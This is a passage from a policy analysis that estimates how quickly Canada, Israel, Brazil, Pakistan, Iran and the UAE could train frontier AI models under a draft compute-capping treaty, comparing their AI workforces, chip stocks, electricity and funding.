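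Most of the workforce figures are inferences. Interface lists 84 countries, apparently from the largest AI workforce to the smallest. Germany, which ranks fifth in the world with about 117,000 AI workers, is fifth on the list. Singapore, Israel, Switzerland and Ireland, whose totals can be calculated from Interface's per-capita figures, also appear in the right order. Pakistan is listed between Singapore (42,000) and Israel (31,000), Brazil between Israel and Switzerland (29,000), and Iran and the UAE between Switzerland and Ireland (about 23,000). These totals cover all three tiers, so they measure the size of a workforce better than its skill.

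### Canada

Canada barely counts as short of chips any more. It has 300 megawatts of AI data-centre capacity, according to a BCG estimate cited by Nichols (2026) in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*. That is about 1% of Stanford HAI's world total of 29.6 gigawatts, or some 170,000 H100-equivalents if Canada's data centres are typical. Canada also has at least 7% of the AI workers in Interface's data, so its share of workers is about seven times its share of computing capacity. India's ratio is about 110 when only the Mission's 25,000 operational chips count, or 70 with every chip the Mission had onboarded by December 2025. Adding the Chinese workers missing from Interface's data could halve Canada's ratio, and a stricter definition of "AI worker" might remove the rest of the gap between its two shares.

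Canadian companies still complain of a shortage, because foreigners control most of the chips. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes the country's AI data centres as largely foreign-owned. Developers of new sites prefer foreign tenants with good credit to Canadian start-ups. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," the start-up founder Ali Asaria told BetaKit. In November 2026 the federal government promised to help Canadian companies get access to 500 megawatts, partly by guaranteeing buyers for the computing time.

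A speaker quoted in Research Money's *Sustainable, sovereign AI requires a national clean electricity grid* said some of Canada's research institutes were short by 200,000 GPUs. That is more than the country's entire estimated stock, so the figure was probably closer to what the institutes would like to have than to a measured shortfall.

Electricity is the main obstacle to data-centre growth in Canada. The United States has seven times as many AI authors and inventors as Canada but 29 times as much data-centre capacity of all kinds (40.6 gigawatts against 1.4), based on figures from the law firm BLG (2026). Seitlheko expects the grid to limit large projects in the near term (*Data Centers in a Grid Constrained World*, 2026). Alberta and British Columbia already restrict new grid connections, according to The Logic.

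The telecoms company Bell began building a 300-megawatt site in Saskatchewan in April 2026 and expects to open it in stages during 2027, which would double Canada's AI capacity. TechRadar's *New $50 billion buildout investment will build Canada’s largest data center* reports that Bell wants to add another 900 megawatts but must supply the power itself. Other plans are less certain. Telus, another telecoms company, has left two Vancouver projects that were part of a plan for more than 60,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Western Standard's *Telus pulls out of two Vancouver AI data centre projects*. The developer says it will go ahead with a new partner.

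On paper, Canada could break out faster than India. Under the assumptions used for India, all of Canada's chips together would match the frontier after three and a half months of training. Canada has an experienced team at Cohere, a Toronto company that has trained its own language models since 2019. If pooling the chips took eight months, the project would take about a year. But the Canadian government would have to seize most of those chips from American companies, and few countries depend as heavily on the United States.

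A planned public supercomputer would give the Canadian government its own chips. Applications to build it opened in April 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026). Raffel estimates in *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP* (2026) that the C$980 million budget might buy 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, equal to about 23,000 H100s. That is close to what the IndiaAI Mission had running in January. A frontier training run would take just over two years on the Canadian machine.

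Canada loses companies more readily than researchers. Its net outflow in 2025 was only 85 people, although it was attracting people around 2020. But according to the government's strategy, nearly 70% of start-ups led by Canadians end up headquartered abroad. The $100,000 H-1B fee won't do much to keep Canadian engineers at home, because many of them can work in the United States under a separate visa for Canadian and Mexican professionals. Canada may gain more from the fee by attracting Indians who can no longer afford to move to the United States.

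### Israel

Israel is still short of chips in 2026, but its AI workers are unusually skilled. It ranks twelfth in Interface's list of AI workforces but seventh in tier 2 talent, so an exceptionally large share of its AI workers must specialise in deep learning. Nvidia's Israeli engineers design much of the networking equipment that connects GPUs in large clusters. Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has an office in Tel Aviv. Israel could probably fill a core team of 20 to 50 experienced people more easily than India. At the 2025 rate, it loses only about two AI authors and inventors a month.

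On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that four companies would build AI data centres in Israel with its chips. The companies have bought more than 200,000 GPUs and will install them in phases through 2030, according to Wrobel's *Nvidia and partners to deploy over 200,000 AI chips at data centers*. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) reports that this would increase the country's stock about twentyfold, which implies that Israel has around 10,000 GPUs today. If those 10,000 are equivalent to H100s, Israel has 1.9% of the AI workers and 0.06% of the chips, a ratio of about 33. Training a model to match the frontier on 10,000 H100s would take five years.

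Wrobel's article puts the cost at several billion dollars, while Globes gives $25 billion to $30 billion. The Globes estimate is more likely to be right, since 200,000 Vera Rubin chips would cost about $30 billion at the price Yotta's chief executive gave in India.

Power could delay the project. Globes expects it to need 450 to 500 megawatts, which is at most 2.5 kilowatts for each of the 200,000 chips. That is enough for the previous generation of Nvidia chips, but Vera Rubin chips need 3.5 to 5.1 kilowatts each at the sites planned in India and Japan. Either many of the chips will be older models or the data centres will need far more electricity. Globes also reports that Israel has had a freeze on electricity licences for data centres since July.

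If the chips do arrive, they'll equal 400,000 to 800,000 H100s, and Israel could match today's frontier with less than two months of training. Yet Israel might look even shorter of chips, relative to the rest of the world, than it does now. The world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and four more years at that rate would multiply it by more than a hundred, while Israel's computing power would grow 40- to 80-fold. The ratio of workers to chips helps identify states like India, but the absolute number of chips matters more under a pause that holds the frontier still.

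Foreign companies will run much of the new capacity. Crusoe is American and Nebius is Dutch, and both could lock their servers from abroad. But Israel also aims for a national total of 300,000 GPUs, with about 100,000 of them for universities, the government, the defence sector and start-ups. Chips that the defence ministry runs itself would be much more useful for a breakout and much harder for inspectors to see.

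### Brazil

Brazil has about as many AI workers as Israel but fewer top specialists. It has twice as many AI authors and inventors as Israel, but only 18% of them have a PhD, almost the same share as in India. Software engineers, whose experience is useful for supporting roles, make up a larger share of this group in Brazil than in any other country in Stanford HAI's data. If the share of AI workers with experience of very large training runs were the same in Brazil as in India, Brazil would have 12 to 58 such people. If one in four were willing to join, the government could recruit 3 to 14, too few for a core team.

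No American rule singles out Brazil, so like India it can buy whatever chips it can pay for. Brazil would need about 35,000 Vera Rubin chips to match the 140,000 H100-equivalents that India would have after its firm orders. They would cost a little over $5 billion at Yotta's price, plus perhaps $500 million for the building. Brazil's 2024 national AI plan budgets 23 billion reais, or about $4 billion, over several years for everything from training courses to supercomputers. A determined government could still afford the chips, since the bill would be 1% to 2% of a year's federal spending excluding debt payments, but it would have to justify the expense to a congress that has more popular uses for the money.

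The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* listed Brazil, along with Canada and the UK, among the significant players that had slowed down and needed to overcome bureaucratic and investment problems. Geopolitical Futures' *The Great Data Center Race* describes Brazil as positioning itself to be Latin America's leading digital hub. Brazil has 197 data centres to India's 153 in Stanford HAI's data, but a small storage room and a large AI cluster each count as one.

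### Pakistan

Pakistan probably has more AI workers than Israel or Brazil, although most of them are likely to be ordinary software developers. Using India's proportions again, it could recruit between 3 and 20 people with experience of very large training runs. Only the top of that range would be enough for the smallest workable core team. Pakistan's government would have to find most of that team among Pakistanis working abroad, and nobody seems to know how many of them have this experience.

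Electricity is less of a problem than one might expect. In May 2025 Pakistan's finance ministry said it would set aside 2,000 megawatts of surplus power for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. That is more than the total capacity of India's data centres in the first half of 2026. This much power would run more than a million H100s, which would cost over $40 billion.

Pakistan has far less money than that. Even 6,250 Vera Rubin chips, equal to 25,000 H100s, would cost over $900 million, and the country has relied on a $7 billion International Monetary Fund loan programme since 2024. IMF officials would notice a purchase of that size in the government's accounts. In October 2023, the US also began requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips to several dozen countries, including Pakistan and the UAE but not India. It could therefore stop a Pakistani order by leaving the licence application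 unanswered.

China is the obvious alternative, since it already supplies most of Pakistan's imported weapons. But the draft treaty would bar China from selling chips to countries outside it, so Pakistan would have to buy them before the treaty took effect or hope that China would violate it. If Pakistan broke out using Chinese chips, the United States would learn as much about China's conduct as about Pakistan's.

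### Iran

Iran can't legally buy American AI chips, so it would have to smuggle them, buy Chinese ones or rent computing power abroad under a false name. Its 23,000 to 29,000 AI workers are enough for the supporting roles, but it would have at most 14 recruits for the core if its proportions matched India's. The real number may well be lower, because sanctions have cut Iranian companies off from large clusters for years. Iranians who can run such clusters learned to do so abroad, and many have strong reasons not to return.

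Smuggling could easily supply enough chips to exceed the draft treaty's cap. A thousand H100s with their servers weigh about 16 tonnes, or a few truckloads, and smugglers have already moved thousands of restricted Nvidia chips into China. But reaching the frontier would take Iran five years of training with 10,000 smuggled H100s, or two years with 25,000, and Iran would have to smuggle in spare parts the whole time. The 10,000 chips would cost about $300 million at normal prices and perhaps twice that on the black market.

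Buying Chinese chips would let Iran avoid the American embargo. Huawei's Ascend 910C has roughly 80% of an H100's peak speed, so 31,000 of them would match India's 25,000. But Huawei has only a small share of the world's AI compute, and to supply Iran, China would have to take chips from its own developers, who are already short of them.

Renting chips may be the easiest way for Iran to reach the cap. At the lowest Indian tender price, 1,000 H100s would cost about $1.2 million for 29 days, and a front company could sign the contract. The draft treaty's inspections would prevent this in member states, but not in data centres outside the agreement.

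Iran also has less protection than the other states if someone discovers a large cluster. Unlike Israel and Pakistan, it has no nuclear weapons to deter a repeat of the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites. After losing centrifuges in those strikes, Iran would probably spread its chips over several hidden sites, which would make them less useful for a single training run.

### Moving people to chips

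The UAE has spent a reported $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, according to Joshi, but it has only about 3,090 AI authors and inventors and fills the gap with foreigners. In Interface's data, the share of its AI workforce with Indian first degrees rose from 28.2% in April 2024 to 33.4% in September 2025. If the workforce stayed the same size, it gained 1,200 to 1,500 Indian-trained people in those 17 months, or 70 to 90 a month. At that rate, the UAE would gain enough people for a 200-person team every two or three months, though few of them will have trained a very large model.

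Moving people to chips is much faster than moving chips to people. A team of 200 can fly to Abu Dhabi in a day, though visas and notice periods might take one to three months. Moving chips takes 7 to 13 months even when a finished hall is waiting. The UAE also builds halls quickly. In a data-centre study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and colleagues (2026) rank it alongside the United States at the top of ten countries, largely because projects there move fastest. A war that slowed Emirati projects by a year and a half would drop the country to fourth. India ranks fifth, but would rise to second if it could build a year faster.

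The engineers could also stay in Bengaluru and use Emirati chips over the internet, which would take days to arrange. The UAE could then end the project just by closing their accounts.

If the engineers moved to the UAE, three governments would each have some control. The UAE would own the buildings and could decide who enters them. The United States would have influence because the UAE needs American chips and learned from the 2023 restrictions how quickly it could lose permission to buy them. India would have some influence over the engineers, since the UAE rarely grants citizenship and most Indian engineers there still hold Indian passports.

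The finished model would be the hardest part to control. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and fits on a portable drive. An engineer could take it home to India and run it on a small fraction of the chips used to train it. The UAE would keep a copy but would struggle to train the next model if the engineers left.

### Grouping the states by what limits them

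Canada and Israel are limited by their supply of electricity. They have experienced people, friendly suppliers and access to capital, so their breakout times will fall as new data centers open, whatever happens to their workforces. An embargo would hurt them only if it began before their chips were delivered.

A lack of money limits Brazil, and it limits Pakistan even more. This is the easiest limit for another country to remove. The United Arab Emirates is already paying for a supercomputer in India, and it could pay for one elsewhere as soon as it and the host government agreed.

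The need for US permission to buy chips limits Iran completely, and limits Pakistan and the UAE as much as Washington chooses. It could eventually limit the other countries too. According to Joshi, the American think tank CNAS found that Nvidia supplied the GPUs for 52% of the government-backed AI infrastructure projects it tracks worldwide. But withholding permission only works before the chips are delivered, and governments are ordering quickly. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts more of these projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

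India is limited by a shortage of experienced people, at least once its ordered chips arrive. Brazil, Pakistan and Iran would face the same limit as soon as they had enough chips, and the UAE can avoid it only by hiring. Because hiring is much faster than training people, two countries working together could break out sooner than either could alone. For example, the UAE could provide the money and the data centres, and India or Pakistan most of the engineers. An agreement that relied on a separate breakout estimate for each country would not account for such partnerships.
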